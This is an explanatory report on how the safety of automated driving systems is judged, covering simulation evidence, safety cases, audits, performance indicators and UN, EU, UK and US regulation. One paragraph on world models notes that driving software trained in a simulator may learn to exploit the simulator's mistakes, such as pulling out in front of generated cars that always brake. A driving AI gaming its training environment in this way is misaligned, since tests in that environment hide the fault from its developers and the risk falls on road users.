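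Some developers have compared generated worlds with real driving. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the car's planned position after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 m between real camera frames and simulated versions of them, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence that the simulated images are realistic enough for ordinary planning. But the disagreement in the other 1% could be dangerous if those frames are concentrated in scenes with pedestrians.

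*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) directly compares how six versions of Xiaomi's driving software performed in the world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings, for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one measure rises as driving improves while the other falls. With only six versions, the 95% intervals are very wide, at about −0.2 to −0.99 and −0.1 to −0.98 respectively. Ranking is useful for choosing between releases, but a world model could rank the versions correctly even if it produced ten times too many dangerous lane changes for every version.

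The other simulated vehicles also have to react realistically. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) checks this in 288 difficult scenarios by comparing 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded traffic on measures such as time to collision and acceleration. But each run lasts only six seconds, and the recordings show how people reacted to the original car, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to an ADS that took a different path. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a similar point about learned simulators, and warn against evaluating a simulator or driving software on the data used to train it.

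Driving software trained inside a world model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if generated cars always brake in time, the software may learn to pull out in front of them, and a test in the same world model would not reveal the problem. *X-World 1.6* reports that the developers' road testers noticed better driving after such training, but gives no figures from the road.

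The speed of simulators is another obstacle to estimating crash rates. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates four frames a second for a car with seven cameras, using two graphics processors. At the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan, a driver would have 30 crashes in 10 million miles. A single simulator running in real time at 25 mph would need about 46 years to cover that distance. *WorldOcc* (2026) simulates which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, without using a learned world model. This is fast, but it can't test whether a network interprets camera images correctly.

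Importance sampling could reduce the mileage, but it requires knowing the probability that a real driver would make each maneuver. A world model that generates images doesn't usually provide this probability. Engineers would have to combine it with a traffic model like Michigan's. The traffic model would choose the maneuvers and calculate the weights, and the world model would generate the images. The crash estimate would then depend on the accuracy of both models.

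## Safety cases: arguing from all the evidence

The Michigan crash estimate covers only Autoware's decisions, and a detection score covers only perception. Before releasing software, a developer has to judge whether such partial results, taken together, are good enough. In a safety case, the developer writes down that judgment and the reasons for it so that other people can look for mistakes.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

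A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car yields to people on crossings". Evidence is any test result, crash record or analysis that bears on the claim, and the argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Authors divide a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. They also list their assumptions, which are statements they take as true without proving them in that part of the case.

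*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of diagramming these arguments. The broadest claim goes at the top of a tree, narrower claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Boxes at the side record context and assumptions, because a claim about a car on dry city streets may be false for the same car in snow.

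A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. Suppose a developer claims that its detector finds pedestrians reliably and cites a score on test images. A log of the car failing to detect a pedestrian is direct evidence against the claim. If the people who labeled the images overlooked some pedestrians, the score is wrong. If the images come from a country with different crossings, the score may be right but a poor guide to how well the detector will work where the car will drive.

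### An argument about pedestrians at crossings

One claim in a safety case might be that an ADS handles pedestrians at marked crossings on city streets in daylight without unreasonable risk. An argument for it might have four parts.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects everyone on or near the crossing by the time the car is 50 m away | Detection scores for each distance, type of weather and group of pedestrians | The test images contain no wheelchair users, or the detector misses the same person in many frames in a row |
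| The car yields to the people it detects | Scenario tests with pedestrians who hesitate, run or step out late | Engineers left out a situation, or the car approaches too fast for any driver to stop |
| The fleet injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers would | Crash records and a human benchmark | Most of the miles come from older software, or the benchmark is too high |
| The company would notice if any of this stopped being true | Monitoring records, and drills in which engineers plant a fault | The monitor relies on the detector, so it can't count people the detector never finds |

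The 50 m figure comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), in which Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues worked out the detector's part of such an argument for British roads. They also required the detector to detect each person in at least four of five frames and place them within 50 cm of their true position. They assumed that people cross only at the crossing, so a separate claim would have to cover someone who steps into the road before the crossing.

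Their reasoning for the 50 m contains a mistake. They concluded that a car traveling at 60 km/h and losing 20 km/h every second needs about 50 m to stop. That car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes 25 m. It would travel 50 m in three seconds if it didn't brake. Losing 20 km/h per second is also 5.6 m/s², which is above California's threshold for hard braking. Stopping within 50 m requires only 2.8 m/s², so the requirement is sensible even though the reasoning is wrong. A reviewer who checked only that each requirement had a written justification would have missed the mistake.

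Gauerhof and colleagues then tested a detector against their requirements, and it fell well short. Averaged over settings that allow different numbers of false alarms, it missed 29% of pedestrians. It did worst at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. Of people only 50 to 75 pixels tall in the image, who are usually the farthest away, it missed 47%, or 62% when something hid most of the person.

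The data also had gaps. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so they didn't include Britain's pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic. They showed no fog, nobody running, no people with disabilities and few pedestrians as far away as 50 m. The researchers couldn't check the one-in-five rule because they lacked the software to test the detector on sequences of frames. On this evidence, the first claim in the table fails, and so does any argument that depends on it.

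The claim about injuries has much better support, at least for Waymo, whose cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. But that figure combines crashes at all locations, so a fleet could achieve it and still do badly at one type of crossing.

Even if all four narrower claims were true, the broad claim could be false, because none of the four covers what a car does after a collision. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. The argument needs a fifth claim, that after hitting someone the car stays where it is until a person has checked the scene. A missing claim is hard to notice because all the evidence in the case may be correct.

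*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, starts from losses instead of their causes to try to avoid such gaps. It sets a maximum frequency for each type of loss, such as injuring a pedestrian, and adds a category for any other loss, so the list is complete by definition. Dragging someone would count as a loss even if nobody had foreseen it. But engineers must still estimate how often each loss will happen, and they would have underestimated this one if they hadn't thought of its cause. Gyllenhammar and colleagues acknowledge that this estimation is still an open research problem.

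### What the standards contribute

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its publisher, UL, describes it as a list of topics that developers have to address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the main chapters consist of numbered clauses with more detailed prompts. The standard classifies each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall to avoid. Working through such a list would help a developer notice overlooked topics, such as maintenance or damaged road signs.

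A developer can follow UL 4600 without meeting any particular level of safety because, according to UL, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for performance and no acceptable level of risk. Its scope, as listed by the standards database GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The 2023 edition, the most recent in the ANSI standards store, also leaves out the effect of human supervisors, so it is of limited use for test cars with safety drivers.

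Other standards help developers produce evidence for particular parts of the case. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working as the car approaches a crossing. ISO 21448 deals with equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with errors specific to AI, including those caused by gaps in the training data.

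Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how they fit together for a stop-sign detector. An analysis under ISO 26262 sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get the permitted chance of missing any one sign. They then consider how many frames the decision software needs and how far away the car must start braking, and require the detector to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m. Other requirements limit false detections, which could cause rear-end collisions, and errors of more than 1.2 m in the sign's position.

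The derivation doesn't state how many missed signs are permitted, so a reader can't check that the 95% figure follows from that number. It may not follow if the detector tends to miss the same sign in every frame, so the safety case also needs evidence about how the misses cluster.

### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template argument, and these arguments together form the safety case.

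Engineers first decide what a pedestrian detector has to do, given the rest of the car. If radar also finds pedestrians, for example, the camera software may not need to be as good. They then translate "identify pedestrians" into measurable requirements, such as recognizing that someone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and doing so whatever the person's pose.

The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. A detector's score depends partly on how people labeled the images, so a safety case has to justify the labels as well as the score.

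The remaining stages cover training the model, testing it on data its developers didn't use, and installing it in the car. Engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure at any of them. For example, if the detector misses people in fog, the engineers may need to collect images taken in fog or exclude fog from the ODD.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements for that component are correct. If nobody specified what the car should do after a collision, even a perfect AMLAS argument for the detector wouldn't reveal the omission. AMLAS is also designed mainly for networks that learn from labeled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative AI. It is therefore a poor fit for an end-to-end driving network trained partly by reinforcement learning, which may also have no separate detector to make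 claims about.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows that researchers can publish a complete case of this kind. It applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulator. Braking for pedestrians is a much smaller task than driving a car through a city, and no company had to reveal its commercial software.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo sorts hazards into architectural, behavioral and operational ones. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo employees, gives an example of each. A blind spot caused by the position of the sensors is an architectural hazard, driving too close to other road users is a behavioral one, and a malicious person getting into the car is an operational one.

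*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, lists twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a software release is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak performance, poor specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and how much harm this could cause |
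| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other people's surprising actions, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and driving too slowly |
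| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in scenario tests and in driving |
| Vulnerable road users | All the results that concern pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how many of these the tests cover |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each known bug |
| Risk management | Individual risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce them |
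| Field safety | New sources of harm that appear in service |

Each method has an expert in charge, who reports on the new release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. Waymo's Safety Board then approves the targets and makes the final decision about the release. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although single events have led Waymo to stop or restrict a release. The board weighs the results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, such different risks currently can't be added up in one number.

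The board can also approve a release with limits on where it drives, how many miles it covers and how quickly it reaches the whole fleet. Suppose a release has an unknown fault that injures someone once every 10 million miles, and the board allows only a million miles at first. The chance of an injury in that phase is about 10%, so the limit protects the public. But a phase without injuries is weak evidence that the release has no such fault, because a release with the fault would have about a 90% chance of the same result.

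Unlike the release decision, the safety case tests the whole process, according to Favarò and colleagues. It is meant to show that consistent use of these methods will keep risk acceptable from one release to the next. For each criterion, the people who write the case argue that the criterion is reasonable and that the evidence for meeting it is credible, using a table with columns for evidence, limitations and counterarguments. They are separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias.

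Waymo has published the criteria, the template for the arguments, the roles of the people who decide, details of some methods and the crash record of its fleet. It hasn't published the safety case itself or the results that the board sees before each release. The 2025 paper leaves out the targets on the grounds that industry and regulators first have to agree on how to measure the remaining risk. In the high-severity criterion, for example, the threshold for prioritizing a type of situation appears only as "X%".

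Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo's criteria are sensible, but not what results Waymo requires to meet them. Compliance with traffic law is one of the twelve criteria, yet Waymo sent most of its fleet the release that caused the school bus failures. Waymo may have had no test in which a car waits behind a bus for long enough, or its cars may have passed such a test and then failed on the road. Someone with access to the safety case could find out which, and whether other claims rely on the same test.

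### Aurora's trucks and the independent audits

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its Safety Case Framework in August 2021 (*Aurora unveils first-ever Safety Case Framework*, Aurora, 2021). The top-level claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five claims below it concern normal driving, driving with faults, learning from problems, coping with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company's trustworthiness.

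Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* distinguishes evidence about the product, such as test results, from evidence about the process that produced it. A safety case needs both, because a good test result is weak evidence if engineers ran the test ten times and kept the best score. Aurora also writes separate cases for test vehicles with a human operator and for driverless vehicles, because the operator's training is relevant only when a vehicle has an operator.

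In 2025, Aurora committed to closing the safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston before starting driverless service there. Closing a case means deciding that every claim in it has enough support. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* describes the 75-page report that the company published before the launch. Aurora has since closed cases for several releases, according to its *Guiding the Industry*.

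The main difference from Waymo is that Aurora has published a tree of claims, while Waymo has published the criteria for its decisions. Neither company gives outsiders enough evidence to check its conclusion. Gyllenhammar and colleagues looked through both companies' published material for ideas they could reuse, but found it too vague to apply directly.

Both companies have hired outside auditors. *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo writes and manages its safety case. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that the policies were being followed. They found that the program met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and the recommendations of an industry group. They also approved the remote assistance program after visiting it for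 several days.

These audits examined procedures, and a company can follow good procedures for writing a safety case and still include a false claim in it. The release with the school bus fault was already on the road when Waymo announced the audit results in November 2025. Two months later, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Neither event contradicts the auditors, who hadn't said that every release was free of faults or that workers never made mistakes.

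Edge Case, a safety consultancy, examined Aurora's safety case itself in more depth during a three-month audit in 2026. It reviewed the structure of the whole case and examined the evidence for a sample of claims it had chosen. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained.

How much a sample can show depends on its size, which the announcement doesn't give. If auditors checked 60 randomly chosen claims and found no problems, up to 5% of all the claims could still be faulty, or 50 in a case with 1,000 claims. This is the same 3/n upper limit used for crashes. Auditors can do better by concentrating on the claims whose failure would cause the most harm.

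Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says Urmson has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. The company also has expertise, since Koopman worked with UL to develop UL 4600 while he was at the firm, then called Edge Case Research. Still, the favorable result would be more convincing if it came from an auditor with no ties to Aurora. Another truck developer, Torc, says it uses a third party to assess the framework, arguments and evidence of its safety case.

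### When a measurement reopens the case

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measure with a threshold, used to check whether a specific claim in a safety case still holds. UL 4600 requires developers to use SPIs. Smooth cornering is good for passengers, but a measure of it is an SPI only if a claim about safety depends on it.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) can track how often cars break the rule that a detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five frames. Suppose a developer claims that its cars break this rule on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches to a crossing with someone on it. In a month with 200,000 such approaches, the developer would expect up to 20 violations. If it finds 35, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a fleet with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have that many or more only about 0.15% of the time.

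The violations are hard to count because a car can't log a pedestrian it doesn't detect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring factors that tend to accompany missed pedestrians, such as bad weather or disagreement between several versions of the network. Engineers can also look back through the recordings, since a person the car detects at 30 m was probably already there at 50 m. Anyone the car never detects would still be missing from the count, so people also need to check a random sample of the video.

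After 35 violations, the developer should treat the detection claim and every broader claim that depends on it as unsupported. It then has to decide what the cars may do in the meantime. They might slow down near crossings or stop driving at certain times of day.

Suppose the engineers find that 25 of the 35 violations happened in low winter sun. They could retrain the detector with more images taken in that light, but they should also ask why the original tests didn't reveal the problem. If the test images came mostly from summer, the scores for cyclists and traffic lights may be wrong as well. The developer would have to repair those parts of the case too, even though none of the SPIs for those parts had reached its threshold.

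In October 2025, after its engineers found out why its cars were passing stopped school buses, Waymo had to decide whether to let the cars keep driving near school buses until the update in November. The claim that the cars obeyed the law on stopped school buses was already clearly false.

### Looking for reasons to believe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that preparing the safety case had been the best chance to discover the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people involved had wasted that chance. They assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They left many hazards unresolved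 but gave the impression that the work was complete.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this a weakness of the method and not only of the people who used it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe. In a later paper, which Waymo cites, she also criticizes tree diagrams because their separate branches can make claims look more independent than they are.

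Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Waymo addresses the same problem with the column for counterarguments. The column is useful, but Waymo asks authors to state alternatives there and explain why they rejected them. An objection that nobody can answer therefore has to go under limitations, where it may look less serious than it is.

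Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, also requires the people writing a safety case to search for defeaters and record what they did about each one. They may refute it, change the system, or accept that some doubt remains and explain why it is tolerable. A reviewer can then see which doubts they investigated.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose safe software has a 98% chance of passing a test and dangerous software has a 70% chance. A pass multiplies the odds that the software is safe by only 1.4, so someone who began 50% sure would end up 58% sure. If safe software has an 80% chance of passing a harder test and dangerous software has a 5% chance, a pass multiplies the odds by 16, and the same person would end up 94% sure. Passing a fixed set of scenarios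 may therefore be weak evidence if engineers have used the same set throughout development, because even dangerous software would probably pass it by the end.

This is a good response to Leveson's objection, provided that the people searching for defeaters want to find them. An engineer whose release is late has reasons to stop searching early. A company could give the search to a separate team and judge that team by the problems it finds. It could also plant errors in a copy of the case, such as a missing claim about what happens after a collision, and count how many the reviewers notice.

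### Who checks the case, and what the public can see

Developers choose the claims, run most of the tests and decide when the evidence is good enough. They know the system best, so outsiders couldn't easily write the case for them. But developers also lose money when a release is late. At Waymo, the people who write the case are separate from the test engineers, which helps correct honest mistakes but does less to counter commercial pressure, since everyone involved works for the same company.

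Outside auditors reduce this problem, but only partly if the developer hires them, decides what they may see and controls what they publish. An audit would be stronger if the auditor chose which claims to examine, as Edge Case did, and then published how many it had checked, what problems it had found and whether the developer had fixed them. Readers could learn more from an audit that identified weak claims than from one that only praised the safety case.

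Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of security weaknesses could help attackers, and test results could help competitors. But a company could publish a threshold for pedestrian injuries, and whether each release met it, without revealing how its software works. Regulators and auditors could examine the more sensitive evidence in confidence.

### Numbers that look more certain than they are

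Suppose a safety case depends on five claims and the assessors are 95% sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 77% if the doubts are independent, 95% if they overlap completely, and 75% at worst. A company could report any of these numbers, depending on how it assumes the doubts are related, and it may have no evidence for that assumption. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that the case is missing a claim it needs.

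Researchers have proposed many other, more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They showed that the techniques could produce implausible results and found little evidence that engineers could rely on any of them. Most of the researchers had supported their technique with an example whose answer looked reasonable, rather than with an experiment.

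Waymo's Safety Board weighs the results qualitatively, which avoids a false total but makes the decision harder to check. Two boards could disagree about the same results, and without published rules nobody could tell which board had not followed the rules. In Bloomfield and Rushby's intermediate approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then use probabilities mainly to weigh individual pieces of evidence. Numbers are also more trustworthy when they come from a clear statistical model, as in conservative Bayesian inference from miles driven without a death.

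### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Leveson observed in 2011 that most publications on safety cases offered opinions or advice on how to write them, not data on whether they worked. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But Britain also created new rules on emergency valves and moved offshore safety to a different regulator around the same time, so nobody can attribute later improvements to safety cases alone.

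Supporters can reply that the evidence for other ways of approving complex systems isn't much better, and that a written argument gives reviewers something specific to criticize, such as the mistake about the 50 m braking distance. That is a reason to use safety cases, but not to assume that a vehicle with one is safer than a vehicle without.

Waymo's crash record doesn't show whether safety cases improve safety either. Its fleet has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but this could be because of its sensors, training data or cautious driving, and might have happened without a formal safety case. Cruise's driverless cars had a much worse record, but the two companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much about the effect of a safety case.

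A more useful study would look at the faults that robotaxi companies have found, including the ones behind their recalls. For each fault, researchers would check whether the safety case at the time contained a claim that the fault contradicted, what evidence supported the claim, and whether an SPI gave a warning before the police, journalists or injured people did. Developers would need better ways of finding missing claims if most of the faults contradicted no claim, and better tests if the claims were there but the evidence was wrong. Only the companies have the records, and they would have to let outsiders see the old versions of their cases, including the parts that turned out to be false.

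## What regulators require as proof of safety

Regulators can make a company hand over evidence that outsiders never see, including old versions of its safety case. They also have to choose which kind of evidence to use when deciding whether its cars may drive without a human. Under new UN rules, officials will rely mainly on the company's own safety case and on audits of how it manages safety. The US government requires no proof of safe driving before deployment and acts on what happens afterwards.

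### Two UN rules with different legal effects

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for ADSs. Both require an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after the cars enter service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the committee for a 1958 treaty adopted one set as a UN Regulation, and the committee for a 1998 treaty established the other as a global technical regulation. They are now UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

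Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which a government authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. The global technical regulation also serves countries without type approval, such as the United States, but it has no force until a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 treaty should start that process for some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it can't.

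No manufacturer can obtain an approval under Regulation 185 yet, because it has not taken effect. In its formal notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that this would happen in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

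### What a manufacturer has to show

An automated driving system (ADS) must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules don't define "competent and careful" numerically. Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* has manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase and favors no single approach.

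One manufacturer could therefore use crash rates and another could use a reference driver model. The choice of model also matters, because one of the two in UN Regulation 157 is much more cautious than the other. An authority has to judge both whether the manufacturer picked a fair comparison and whether the car passed.

The rules deliberately set no fixed pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests.

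The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and ADS developers, supported adopting the global technical regulation in a letter to NHTSA but objected to many details of the January draft.

A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds hazards, supervises suppliers, approves releases and learns from incidents. Auditors check that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. In a case like Waymo's school bus failures, they could ask how the company makes sure that a change to its prediction software doesn't alter what a car does behind a bus, but the audit wouldn't show whether the cars stay stopped.

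The authority also assesses whether the manufacturer's simulator is credible. In the draft, this assessment even covered the qualifications of people who work with the simulation tools. The Alliance thinks regulators should look at the simulator's results instead of employees' credentials. This objection is reasonable, since qualified engineers can build a misleading simulator. The Alliance also objects that the draft gave no measure of "sufficient" validation. Without a numerical limit, one authority might accept a simulator that another would reject.

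The manufacturer then submits a safety case, which needs an independent review. The January draft didn't specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests, but these can't replace the safety case. If an authority ran 20 track tests, a car that fails in one of every 20 such situations would still have a 36% chance of passing them all. To show by testing alone that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000, the authority would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

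Some requirements in the draft were absolute. The ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions," the car must obey traffic law, and after a collision it must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. A Cruise car would have broken this last rule when it dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The Alliance points out that help may take a long time to arrive in some places, so a car could block a road for a while. That is a real drawback, particularly if the car blocks an ambulance, but it doesn't justify letting the software move a car that may have someone underneath it.

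### Reporting what happens in service

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, record safety-relevant data on board and report to the authorities. The January draft distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences partly by whether anyone needed medical attention and whether a vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance objects that someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as needing medical attention, and that a trivial bump can damage a sensor and leave an automated car undrivable. It prefers the SGO's thresholds.

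Jang's analysis of American crash reports gives good support to the point about towing, because it found that tows were a poor sign of damage. Waiting for an injury or a tow is also a poor way to detect dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars, for example, passed stopped school buses for weeks without causing an injury or a tow.

Leading indicators might reveal such behavior sooner. In October 2026, the European Commission showed a UN working group how well several of them distinguished crashes from normal driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded human driving. According to the results listed by GlobalAutoRegs, when one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, ranking them by distance to the vehicle ahead rated the crash as riskier 88% of the time, and ranking them by time to collision did so 83% of the time. These results don't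 show that a fleet that follows more closely will crash more often, because vehicles are usually close together just before they collide, so a short distance is partly a description of the crash itself.

Officials are already looking for faults in the new rules. A British paper from September found requirements in Regulation 185 with no instructions for assessing them, and instructions for assessing things the regulation doesn't require. Two authorities could therefore check different things under the same regulation.

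### Who decides before the cars drive

| Place | Decision before deployment | Evidence with the most weight | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | Type approval by an authority | Safety management system and safety case | Takes effect in late January 2027 at the earliest |
| European Union | Type approval by an authority | Traffic scenarios and the manufacturer's documentation | In force, with a cap on numbers for robotaxis |
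| Great Britain | Authorization by the government | Assessment against a Statement of Safety Principles | Act passed in 2024, full scheme not yet operating |
| United States | None for driving behavior | Crash reports and defect investigations | Driving standards at an early stage |
| California | Permit from the DMV | Test mileage and events during testing | In force |

The European Union has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover passenger or freight vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes, and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) relies heavily on scenarios covering ordinary traffic, critical situations and system failures. Because an ADS is too complex to judge from tests alone, the manufacturer must also document that it poses no unreasonable risk.

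The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". A robotaxi would therefore naturally be compared with a human-driven taxi. The definition also combines the risks to all road users, so the cars in Koopman and Widen's imaginary city would not pose an unreasonable risk under it, even though they kill more pedestrians.

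EU approvals have been limited to small series, capped at 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year, according to a Commission text on Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since March 24, 2026 removed the cap for automated valet parking. The amendment did not remove it for robotaxis.

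The cap in European approval law would work quite well as a statistical test, though it was not designed as one. Waymo's fleet of about 3,900 cars drove 50.7 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that mileage per car, 1,500 robotaxis would drive nearly 80 million miles in a year. Human drivers on Waymo's routes would have about 17 serious-injury crashes over that distance. The authorities could learn whether the fleet was much safer or more dangerous than those drivers before allowing a larger one. They would learn little about deaths, since fewer than one would be expected at the American rate.

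Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim could cover harms that per-mile crash rates don't measure, such as the added risk to passengers who switch to robotaxis from much safer buses.

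The Act also requires ministers to monitor how authorized vehicles perform, and makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold or falsify important safety information. In 2025 the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and in 2026 it was still consulting the public on the safety standard. The principles will determine how much evidence a company needs.

China helped lead the work on the global technical regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that the country was using the UN draft as the basis for a national regulation with additional, more detailed provisions. If those provisions include numerical pass marks, approval will depend more on test results in China than under the UN text.

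### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how software drives, so a company could truthfully certify a car that runs red lights. NHTSA can investigate such a car for a safety defect and seek a recall, using evidence such as crash reports filed under the SGO. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue a streamlined version of the SGO's reporting requirements for three more years.

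Much of the current federal work concerns equipment. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes further proposals from October. Until such changes take effect, a company whose car lacks required controls needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox obtained one. According to the Techdirt writer Karl Bode, Tesla didn't go through that process for its Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Whether a car has a brake pedal or an exemption is little evidence of whether its software yields to pedestrians.

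NHTSA wants to set standards for how an ADS drives. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, plans to identify the "behavioral competencies" an ADS needs and tests to measure them. He told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA scheduled its first formal request for comments for October 2026 and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

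NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety cases, construction zones and behavior after a crash. It is accepting comments until July 31, 2027. Voluntary guidance could improve what careful companies do, but it doesn't let NHTSA stop a company that ignores it.

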